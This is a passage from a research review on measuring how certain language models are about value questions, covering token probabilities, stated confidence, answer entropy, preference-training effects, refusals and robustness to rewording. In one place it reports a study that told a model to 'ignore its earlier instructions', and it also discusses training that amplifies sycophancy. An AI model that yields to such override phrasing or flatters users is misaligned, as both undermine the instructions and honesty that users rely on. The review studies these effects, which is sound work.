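The token probabilities had a normalized entropy of 0.17, which on a question with four options is about what a 94% to 6% split between two of them would give. The written percentages had a normalized entropy of 0.86, which corresponds to a split of roughly 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. Human answers averaged 0.77, so the token probabilities were much more concentrated than public opinion, and the written percentages were somewhat less concentrated.

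The measures therefore disagree on the level of certainty and, for a third or more of the questions, on the top answer. They also rank the models differently. Llama had the least concentrated token probabilities but the most concentrated percentages, though three models are too few to conclude much from this. Some of the disagreement on top answers is probably noise, because when the percentages are as evenly spread as 35, 33, 20 and 12, a change of two points can change the top answer.

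*Speak vs. Know* doesn't report whether questions with more concentrated token probabilities also had more concentrated percentages. This rank correlation is the one that matters for certainty, and neither published comparison determines it. A model's percentages could be much flatter than its token probabilities on every question and still rank the questions in the same order of concentration.

The researchers also compared the two distributions for six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three other sets of opinion questions. This time the models answered as members of particular groups. The top answers matched on 71.6% of questions, and average entropy was 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for percentages. Rescaling the token probabilities with a higher temperature can narrow the entropy gap but can't fix a mismatch in the top answer.

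Their remedy is a weighted average of the two distributions. They chose the weights to keep the shape of the percentages while penalizing any change to the top answer under the token probabilities. The top answers then matched on 95.6% of questions, and the distance from human opinion rose only from 28.8% to 33.8%. This is useful for simulating surveys but has little value for measuring certainty, because they fitted the weights to produce that match, and averaging two measures doesn't show what either one measures.

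### Whose opinions the percentages describe

One could object that the written percentages describe people's opinions, not the model's own certainty. The prompt supports this objection because, even without a persona, it tells the model to base the distribution on its "understanding of how humans may respond". The prompt for the token probabilities instead asks for a single simulated answer. A person could, without contradiction, be certain that family is very important and estimate that only 60% of people would say so.

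This objection seems right about the gap in entropy, but it explains less of the mismatch in top answers. When the model has a persona, both prompts are about the same group. The best single guess about a typical respondent from Mongolia, for example, should usually be the answer the model thinks most Mongolians give. Yet in the three models tested on the World Values Survey with personas, the top answers matched on only 60.5% to 64.9% of questions, about the same as without personas.

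The percentages may also reflect little knowledge of people. OLMo's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than in all but one other country, although OLMo was trained on almost no Mongolian text. This is probably because Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options. OLMo scored 0.888 for Mongolia, where 1 is a perfect match, but giving every option the same percentage would have scored 0.863. A model that tends to give nearly equal percentages can therefore appear to know that a public is divided, and could equally appear uncertain about its values.

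A better comparison would ask the model for the probability that each answer is right, regardless of what other people think. It would then correlate the entropy of these stated probabilities with the entropy of the token probabilities across questions. Because its prompt didn't ask for this, *Speak vs. Know* provides good evidence that what models write about opinion differs from what they answer, but only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

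### When repeated choices collapse onto one option

A model's repeated answers can also vary much less than its stated probabilities imply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B pick one of 300 airports as the destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it picked Chicago O'Hare all 300 times. At 1.0, it picked O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest, for an entropy of 0.18 bits. When the model instead wrote out a probability distribution over the destinations, the distribution covered 34 or 35 airports, with an entropy of 3.97 bits at a temperature of 0.2 and 4.25 bits at 1.0.

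This was a pilot experiment with one model and one departure city, and it tested travel choices rather than moral values. Huang and colleagues conclude that a single choice gives the model's best guess, while the written distribution gives its beliefs about all the options. That is plausible, since someone who has to name one destination will name the most likely one every time, however unsure they are. But the experiment doesn't show that the written probabilities are the better measure, because it didn't test whether they were accurate.

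Other work suggests that the collapse comes more from how models produce answers than from conviction. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model with a target of 70% for one option and 30% for the other chose the 70% option in all 200 calls at a temperature of 1. The same paper reports results for 100 combinations of a persona and a question from OpinionQA, a set of US opinion-poll questions, with 50 calls for each. All 50 answers were the same in 57 of the combinations, and the average entropy across all 100 was 9% of the maximum.

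Zero values also limit how closely answer entropy can agree with the other measures. With 57 of 100 entropies at exactly zero, about a third of all pairs are tied (1,596 of 4,950). The token probabilities behind a tied pair might be 0.99 and 0.99999, which a researcher with access to them could still rank. Stated confidence also has ties, because most reports fall on a few round numbers. A low correlation between answer entropy and stated confidence may therefore be partly due to both having too few distinct values.

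### Comparing each measure with a third thing

Several researchers have collected two or three of the measures but compared each with human answers or the truth rather than with each other. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested written percentages, five repeated answers, and answers to five paraphrases. Averaged over five models on World Values Survey questions, the percentages scored 74.6 out of 100 for closeness to human opinion, while the other two methods each scored about 54. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that written distributions tend to be closer to human ones than repeated answers are, with exceptions among models trained specifically on human behaviour.

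These results don't show how well the measures agree. Repeated answers and paraphrases could both score 54 while being wrong on different questions. The same problem affects work on factual questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 hard science questions. Correctness correlated at 0.31 with the consistency of its answers, at 0.21 with its stated confidence, and at 0.19 with the probability it gave to the token "True" when judging its own answer. The first two figures are compatible with any correlation between consistency and stated confidence from −0.86 to 0.99.

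### What factual questions add

The studies that directly correlate the measures use questions with correct answers. Their results may not carry over to questions about values, but they show how large the correlations tend to be and what changes them.

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models factual questions and had them label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than these labels did, once the researchers had chosen a probability cutoff using other questions from the same dataset. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models were Llama 2, an early Mistral and two versions of GPT-3.5. A 2023 study had reached the opposite conclusion.

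Ni and colleagues' correlations are more useful than their ranking of the two methods. Across individual questions, the Spearman correlation between token probability and the stated word was between 0.13 and 0.38. When they sorted the questions by token probability into ten groups and correlated the group averages, the correlation rose to 0.75 or more in six of eight cases. Averaging removes noise and shows that the two measures are related overall, but a researcher can't use that relation to tell which of two answers the model is surer of. The two-word scale also limits the correlation. Llama 2 called about 19% of its answers uncertain, and even if those were exactly the answers with the lowest token probabilities, the correlation would be only about 0.68.

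Kumaran and colleagues found a similar figure in a larger and newer model, Gemma 3 27B, where stated confidence had a correlation of 0.23 with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The correlation was 0.29 when the model stated its confidence in a separate run, after being shown its answer.

Kim and Kang show why studies comparing stated confidence with token probability disagree about which is better. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, they tested how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Changing the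 preceding text therefore reversed which measure scored higher, and the evidence for such a reversal was strong in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning probability, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. The average token score also rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the original prompt, so two researchers studying identical answers could reach very different estimates of certainty if they used different prompts.

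The scores used for this test depend only on the order of the answers, so the change in context must have reordered them. That reordering would also tend to change the rank correlation between token probability and stated confidence. On value questions, researchers should measure both with the same prompt, or at least report a correlation for each prompt they use. This may be less of a concern with lettered options. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a letter, the change in ranking averaged only 0.043, and which signal was better never changed.

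Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, add a behavioural measure, which is whether a model keeps its answer when told to "think again carefully". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on questions about causation and logic. For the two GPT models, they also recorded the token probability of the key word in the answer, such as "yes" or "valid". These models were consistently more likely to keep answers with higher token probabilities, but they still changed many with probabilities around 0.9.

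Stated confidence was much more weakly related to token probability. Both GPT models stated a confidence of 100 on every logic question, so no correlation could be calculated. On the causal questions, Pawitan and Holmes compared answers that had a stated confidence of 95 or more with the rest. They report that GPT-4o's more confident answers had a lower median token probability (0.9770 against 0.9999), but they may have reversed the two numbers.

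Stated confidence was somewhat related to whether a model kept its answer. When asked to reconsider in a separate conversation that did not mention confidence, GPT-4o kept 93% of the causal answers it had rated at 95 or above and 77% of the others. The differences for the other two models were in the same direction but fell just short of significance. But when the request to reconsider came right after the confidence report, GPT-4o and Mistral kept about 98% of their answers regardless of the confidence they had reported. Having just claimed to be confident may make a model stick to its answer, which would inflate any agreement measured within a single conversation.

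### Which pairs agree best

Of the three measures, token probability and answer entropy agree best when the model answers in one word, the temperature is 1 and there are enough replies. Under these conditions, they have to agree. If the model reasons first, they agree only if researchers average the token probabilities over many runs.

Stated confidence agrees only weakly with token probability and answer entropy. On factual questions, its correlation with token probability is typically 0.2 to 0.4, and Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers. Measurement error probably lowers the observed correlations, but nobody has estimated the measures' reliabilities well enough to say by how much. For value questions, these correlations are unknown.

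No study appears to have compared all three measures on the same value questions. *Speak vs. Know* reports token probabilities and written percentages, but the percentages describe people, not the model's own certainty. Liu and colleagues asked four models to state how firm each moral choice was, and also repeated the questions. Depending on the model, the choice was the same in all three rounds in 56% to 98% of cases. They argue that repetition alone doesn't show how sure a model is of its choice, so the obvious test is whether stated firmness correlates with consistency across rounds.

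The missing study of all three measures would be fairly cheap to run with an open model. Researchers could ask the model several hundred value questions, each in two or more wordings, and record the token probabilities and repeated answers for each. In separate conversations, they would ask how clear the model is about its view and how confident it is that the view is correct. Comparing results across wordings would give an estimate of each measure's reliability. The number of questions matters because, with only 100, an observed correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.59. After correction for reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, that interval runs from 0.49 to above 1.

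## How preference training and refusals change the measures

Post-training can turn a mild leaning into an answer the model gives almost every time, and it can teach the model to decline to answer. Both effects change the certainty scores, and a researcher who sees only the post-trained model can't tell by how much.

### How preference training sharpens an answer

In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward function $r$ that scores the preferred replies higher. They then train the model to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard objective:

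$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the original model, $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the trained model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models have the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

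To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution that multiplies each original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z$$

Training can't change $Z$, and the divergence can't go below zero, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves the result in the same way. For two answers, $Z$ cancels:

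$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{A})}{\pi^*(\text{B})} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{A})}{\pi_0(\text{B})} + \frac{r(\text{A})-r(\text{B})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the original model leans 60-40 toward "no" on the comforting lie, and "no" has a reward 0.3 higher than "yes". The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Added to the log-odds | Probability of "no" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
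| 1 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.92 bits |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.2 bits |

A reward gap of 0.3 is small. Developers usually fit the reward function so that the gap between two replies matches the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so a gap of 0.3 means that people preferred "no" in 57% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, that slight majority raises the probability of "no" from 60% in the original model to 97%. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, warn about this amplification of slight majorities.

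Unlike changing the temperature on one-word answers, preference training can also change which questions a model looks most certain about, because it adds a different amount to each question's log-odds. If the model also leaned 80-20 on a question about broken promises, and the two answers had equal rewards, training would leave that question at 80-20, and the model would then look more certain about the comforting lie. A reward gap of 0.3 in the other direction would turn the 60-40 leaning toward "no" into a 93-7 leaning toward "yes". To undo these changes, a researcher would need the reward gap for every question, which developers rarely publish.

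Preference training changes answer probabilities most when the model was originally divided between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the shift grows with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original probability. For example, adding 3 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.60 by 0.37 and a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.01.

The same paper shows that for longer replies, the odds depend on each side's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than its average reward, so the highest-scoring replies matter most. Suppose every "no" reply has a reward of 0.5, while half the "yes" replies have 0.2 and the other half, which are warmer in tone, have 0.8. The two sides have the same average reward, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of "yes" rise tenfold, and the probability of "no" falls from 60% to 13%. Raters who only liked a warm tone could therefore leave the model looking fairly certain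 that the lie is right.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training stops earlier, and what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Entropy and calibration on questions with correct answers

The best evidence that training narrows a model's answers comes from mathematics. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct final answers, and the entropy of its token probabilities fell rapidly. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap was smaller, so a high probability was weaker evidence of a correct solution.

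Jin and colleagues also varied the training objective. Adding a term that rewarded low entropy made the overconfidence worse, and adding one that rewarded high entropy reduced it. When they kept entropy near its original level, accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than without the extra term, so the model did not have to lose entropy to get better at the task.

Answer entropy, which is distinct from token entropy, also falls. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 solutions per question from two small models before and after similar training, and grouped them by final answer. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right, where the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. In mathematics, an answer key exposes these errors, but a value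 question has no such key, so the same fall in entropy would look like a firmer view.

The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten replies to each question in a set about common misconceptions, grouped the replies by shared word pairs, and counted the questions where all ten fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, this share was 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. In another model family, it rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after training on example replies, and to 4.0% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward function. A third family, whose recipe also included DPO, reached only 0.5%. Because the grouping was based on shared word pairs, some of these differences may reflect wording rather than content.

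Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, often gets worse too. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made this well known by comparing the model before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that calibration can suffer even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not reliably so when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

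Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining penalizes miscalibration. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to lower it. Preference training has no such penalty, because its objective rewards the preferred answer however strongly the model already favours it.

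### Base and post-trained models on value questions

Fewer studies make direct comparisons on value questions, and the clearest ones ask models to predict people's answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict other answers from the same person. They measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the person's real answer.

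| Model | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

After post-training, the typical probability Gemma assigned to the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Its top guess was correct about as often as before, but it was far more confident when it was wrong. Llama changed much less, which again suggests that the training recipe matters.

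In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), models predicted how political candidates would answer yes/no questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55.2%, with a spread of ±9.0 points. After post-training, the average was 50.4% and the spread was ±41.0 points, so most probabilities had moved close to 0 or 100%. Post-training also improved accuracy on this task, so some of the added confidence was justified.

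Neither result measures how certain a model is of its own values, and the order of the answer options can distort a direct test. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models chose the first listed option on about 95% to 100% of opinion questions. A score from only one option order would make these models look very certain, when they were mostly choosing by position.

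Post-training can also change which kind of variation remains in a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that differences between paraphrases of a prompt made up a larger share of the total variation in the chat version. Repeating one wording would therefore miss a larger share of the chat model's inconsistency than of the base model's.

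### Manufactured certainty or a firmer value

When training turns a 60-40 leaning into a 97-3 answer, it may have only inflated the probability while the model's preference stayed mild. It may instead have instilled a firmer value, much as parents can make a child sincerely honest by rewarding honesty.

A base model predicts text, so its 60-40 split may be an estimate of how writers divide on the question. This casts doubt on the first interpretation, which assumes that the split was the model's real degree of certainty. A better way to choose between the interpretations is to test whether the trained answer behaves like a firm value, for example whether the model extends it to new topics and keeps it under pressure.

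Liu, Xu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for manufactured certainty. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and wrote 25 rewordings of each. They then trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, and measured confidence as 1 minus the normalized entropy of the option probabilities. With a balanced mixture, nothing in the data favoured either group overall. These were the average confidence scores:

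| Training on the balanced mixture | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Example answers only | below 0.25 |
| Example answers, then DPO | about 0.7 |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning, then DPO | nearly 0.8 |
| Example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | over 0.9 |

For the most part, the models in all four rows agreed with the two groups about equally often. Those trained with DPO had become confident on individual questions even though the data favored neither group overall.

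Small accidental imbalances may explain part of this. With 25 rewordings, no question can have an exact tie. If answers were assigned at random, about four questions in ten would have a split of 15 to 10 or more uneven. The study used $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, if the model starts with an even leaning, the formula turns a 15-10 split into a probability of 98%, so a difference of five examples would make the model look nearly certain.

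Confidence was also near 1 for every mixture when the models reasoned first. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more confident, but they measured the option probabilities after a single reasoning trace, which had usually already determined the answer.

The researchers also pushed one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, toward the opposing group's answers. In one test, they told it to ignore its earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer. Among versions trained in two stages that ended up leaning Democratic, this flipped 39% of answers if the model was neutral after the first stage and 14% if it already leaned Democratic. The later training method explained little of the difference. So DPO raised confidence a lot without an obvious gain in resistance, but the researchers didn't test whether individual high-confidence answers were harder to flip.

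Dierking and colleagues' results better fit the idea of a firmer value. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. They also increasingly argued for it in their own words, which they wouldn't do if they had only learned a trick of the answer format.

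But the same training made the models worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposing view. A person who firmly believes in individualism can usually still recognize a collectivist answer. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. So a model can keep giving the same answer because it no longer recognizes the alternative, and persistence alone doesn't show that training instilled a firm value.

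### How to count refusals

Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the comforting lie 100 times. It refuses 60 times, answers "no" 36 times and answers "yes" 4 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the split between "no" and "yes" is 90-10 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the researcher counts refusal as a third answer, the entropy is 1.16 bits.

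The chain rule for entropy connects the two figures. With $\rho$ as the share of refusals,

$$H_{\text{all}} = H(\rho) + (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{answers}}$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the model will answer. The second is the uncertainty about which answer it will give, weighted by how often it gives one. Here the terms are 0.97 bits and 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19 bits, for a total of 1.16 bits. Most of the total therefore comes from the model's inconsistency about whether to answer.

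Counting refusals as a separate answer can lower the entropy as well as raise it. If a model refuses 95% of the time and splits its remaining answers evenly between "yes" and "no", its entropy is 1 bit without the refusals and 0.34 bits with them. A model that always refuses has zero entropy, the same as one that always says "no". A study should therefore report the refusal rate and the entropy of the remaining answers separately, since readers can calculate the entropy with refusals from those two figures.

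Dropping refusals also shrinks the sample. If a model refuses 60% of the time, ten replies leave about four answers. Four answers drawn from a 90-10 split all agree 66% of the time.

### Why dropping refusals biases the result

Dropping refusals leaves less data, but it distorts the split between answers only if the model's refusal rate depends on the answer it would otherwise have given. Suppose that, without any refusals, the model would say "no" 60 times and "yes" 40 times, but it refuses in 20% of the "no" cases and 80% of the "yes" cases, perhaps because it was trained not to recommend lying. That leaves 48 "no" answers and 8 "yes" answers, a split of 86-14. The entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.59 bits, so the model looks more certain, but only because it refused more often when it would have said "yes".

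Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Researchers can't detect the problem from the remaining answers, because a model that never refused and had a true 86-14 split would produce the same proportions. A larger sample doesn't help either.

One remedy is to report a worst-case range. In the example with 60 refusals, the true share of "no" could be anywhere from 36%, if every refusal replaced a "yes", to 96%, if every refusal replaced a "no". The entropy could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1 bit. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) calculates such ranges for how much a model's survey answers change with the political ideology a user mentions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the range was −0.045 to 1.146, so the missing answers could in principle have reversed the direction of the effect.

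Filling in the missing answers is riskier. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves refusals out of its main analysis and, as a check, replaces them with the question's most common answer. This is a reasonable way to check which way a model leans, but it would be misleading as a measure of certainty because it turns 36 "no" answers and 60 refusals into 96 "no" answers.

Refusals also distort comparisons between groups and between models. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a bias test which filters out refusals can't detect that a model refuses more often for some groups than others, though its own refusal data come from one small model. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, notes that its scores without refusals cover a different subset of replies for each model, and uses them only to compare each model with itself.

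### What a refusal or a neutral answer expresses

A model can refuse a question ("I can't advise you on this") or give a neutral answer that takes no side ("It depends on what she would want to know"). Either response could reflect uncertainty, a trained policy of not taking sides, or a settled view that the choice belongs to the user. If the daughter asks whether to show the hospital notes to her brother, a model might reply "that's your decision" every time. If this is its settled view, an entropy of zero is the right score, and dropping the replies would discard the attitude the researcher wanted to measure.

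If neutral answers reflect uncertainty, they should be most common on questions where the model splits almost evenly when forced to choose, and rarer when the prompt settles a relevant fact. A strong preference in a single forced choice doesn't rule out uncertainty, because preference training may have exaggerated it. The pattern across many questions is more informative.

Refusals that come from a trained policy should depend more on topic and phrasing than refusals that come from uncertainty. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in several languages. Gemini refused 98% of the brief versions in German but 13% when the prompt gave the full context. Some of this drop could come from reduced uncertainty, because the full context gives the model more information. Differences between languages are harder to explain by uncertainty. Grok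 refused 50% to 73% of the longer versions in French and 22% to 27% in German. Mistral refused 42% of the brief questions in Romansh, which inflated its share of "yes" votes in that language.

Neutral answers also become more common after post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on political stances drawn from politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that a policy of political neutrality may explain the rise. It could also mean that post-trained models make better use of a neutral option when the prompt offers one.

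The paper's results on consistency depended on whether neutral answers were counted. When they were, Gemma's agreement across prompts fell from 60.8% to 49.5% after post-training. When neutral and "not sure" responses were excluded, agreement barely changed, from 67.8% to 68.2%. Post-training had made Gemma less consistent about whether it took a side, but when it did take one, its choice was about as consistent as before.

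A settled view that the choice belongs to the user is the hardest to identify, because the same training could produce both the view and the policy. If the view is real, the model should give the same reason in different languages and phrasings, defend the view when asked whether assistants should take sides, and help equally well with whichever option the user picks. A model that says "that's your decision" and then writes a much better letter for one side would fail the last of these tests.

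### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on choices where indecision is easy to understand. Two patients who differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents need the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not hold for current models. Each model answered the same 14 cases 60 times at a temperature of 1.

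People chose the less popular patient in a case 17.31% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. This comparison is little evidence of how certain the models are, because the human figure measures disagreement between people, who may each have been quite sure. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on other grounds, arguing that a single model that advises many people should reflect the range of human judgments.

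A later experiment is more relevant because it let respondents express indecision by choosing to flip a coin. People chose the coin flip fairly evenly across the cases, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin flip with other options, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed indecision, but the models rarely did so under any wording.

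The researchers then tried to train four open models to show indecision, using the decisions of 132 people who had each judged 40 cases. They used 30 of each person's cases for training and the other 10 for testing. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin flip. Afterwards, they chose it in a substantial share of cases, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy at predicting people's decisions rose from 45% to 66%.

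The trained models were poor at predicting when people would be undecided. When the models predicted a coin flip, the person had actually made a choice more than 60% of the time. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate.

Some of these errors were probably unavoidable. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, and some people are much more willing to flip a coin than others. If people flipped a coin in a quarter of cases, and a model flipped equally often but at random, 75% of its flips would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 75% of the person's flips. Two simple classifiers trained only on these decisions reached 64% and 67% accuracy, about the same as Qwen3-14B, which suggests that predictions based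 on the patient descriptions can't be much more accurate.

The experiment showed that training on a few thousand examples can make a model that never expressed indecision express it often. How often a model says it is undecided therefore depends heavily on its training examples, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model has settled views.

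## Whether high-certainty answers resist rewording and argument

Preference training can make a slight leaning look nearly certain, so a high certainty score alone is weak evidence of a firm answer. A better test is to reword the question or argue with the model, then check whether the answers with the highest certainty scores change least.

### Eleven versions of the same dilemma

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested rewording using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

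Another model then wrote eleven edited versions of each post. Three made trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, for example by retelling the story in the third person. Six added a line meant to shift the blame, such as a claim that everyone the narrator had asked sided with the narrator. The four models gave about 129,000 verdicts on these versions.

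Overall, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, meaning they differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. Trivial edits flipped 7.5%, about the rate expected from the models' inconsistency on unedited posts. The blame-shifting lines flipped 10.8%, and the changes in point of view flipped 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran the unedited versions of 200 randomly chosen posts 15 times each at a temperature of 0.4. They calculated normalized entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted a flip whenever the verdict on an edited version differed from the verdict in run 1. Excluding run 1 from the entropy calculation matters because an unusual verdict in that run would otherwise both raise the entropy and create flips.

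Entropy predicted flips in all four models, with correlations on the held-out run from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the held-out figures are safer to use. According to the fitted curves, the chance of a flip roughly doubled, from 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 to between 35% and 55% at 0.4.

### How much of the link is sampling noise

Even when one run is held out, entropy can predict flips that the edits didn't cause. Suppose editing a post has no effect, and a model blames the narrator with a probability of 0.9 in every version. Two runs will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With a probability of 0.99, where entropy is lower, they will disagree only about 2% of the time.

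This effect is large enough to matter here. The table compares the reported flip rates with how often two runs of an unedited post would disagree at the same entropy. The ranges in the last column depend on how many verdicts the runs are spread over.

| Normalized entropy | Flips after an edit | Expected disagreement without any edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15–25% | 2–3% |
| 0.4 | 35–55% | 28–45% |

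The edits clearly changed some verdicts, since 15% is far above 3%. But sampling alone could produce the whole increase between the two rows, so the results give little evidence that the edits had more effect where the model was less certain. These figures are rough because an entropy estimated from 14 runs is noisy, and that noise flattens the fitted curve and could hide a real effect. A better test would subtract, for each dilemma, the rate at which unedited runs disagree.

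### Changing the answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for a verdict without changing the post. Normally, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In the first variation, it explained first. In the second, they moved the same instructions to the system message, the text that a developer supplies ahead of the user's. In the third, the model received only the post and replied freely, and another model classified the reply by verdict. The format results in this table come from 100 unedited posts.

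| Model | Normalized entropy | Flips: point of view | Flips: explanation first | Flips: system message | Flips: free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy and gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts. Yet moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, about twice DeepSeek's rate. Some of this gap may come from how van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the posts. They picked equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts GPT-4.1 had given, so the sample contained an unusually large share of the verdicts that model changes easily.

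Sorting errors probably explain some of the flips in free-form replies, since two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on only 66%. But the share of verdicts in which the model blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, a drop that sorting errors can't easily explain.

Near-zero entropy under one prompt may not carry over to another, partly because of the low sampling temperature. If a model favors a one-token verdict by 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the probability of that verdict rises to 0.97 at a temperature of 0.4, and 15 runs will all agree 63% of the time. The measured entropy is then zero, even though a change of format that shifts the log-odds by only 1.39 would cancel the preference.

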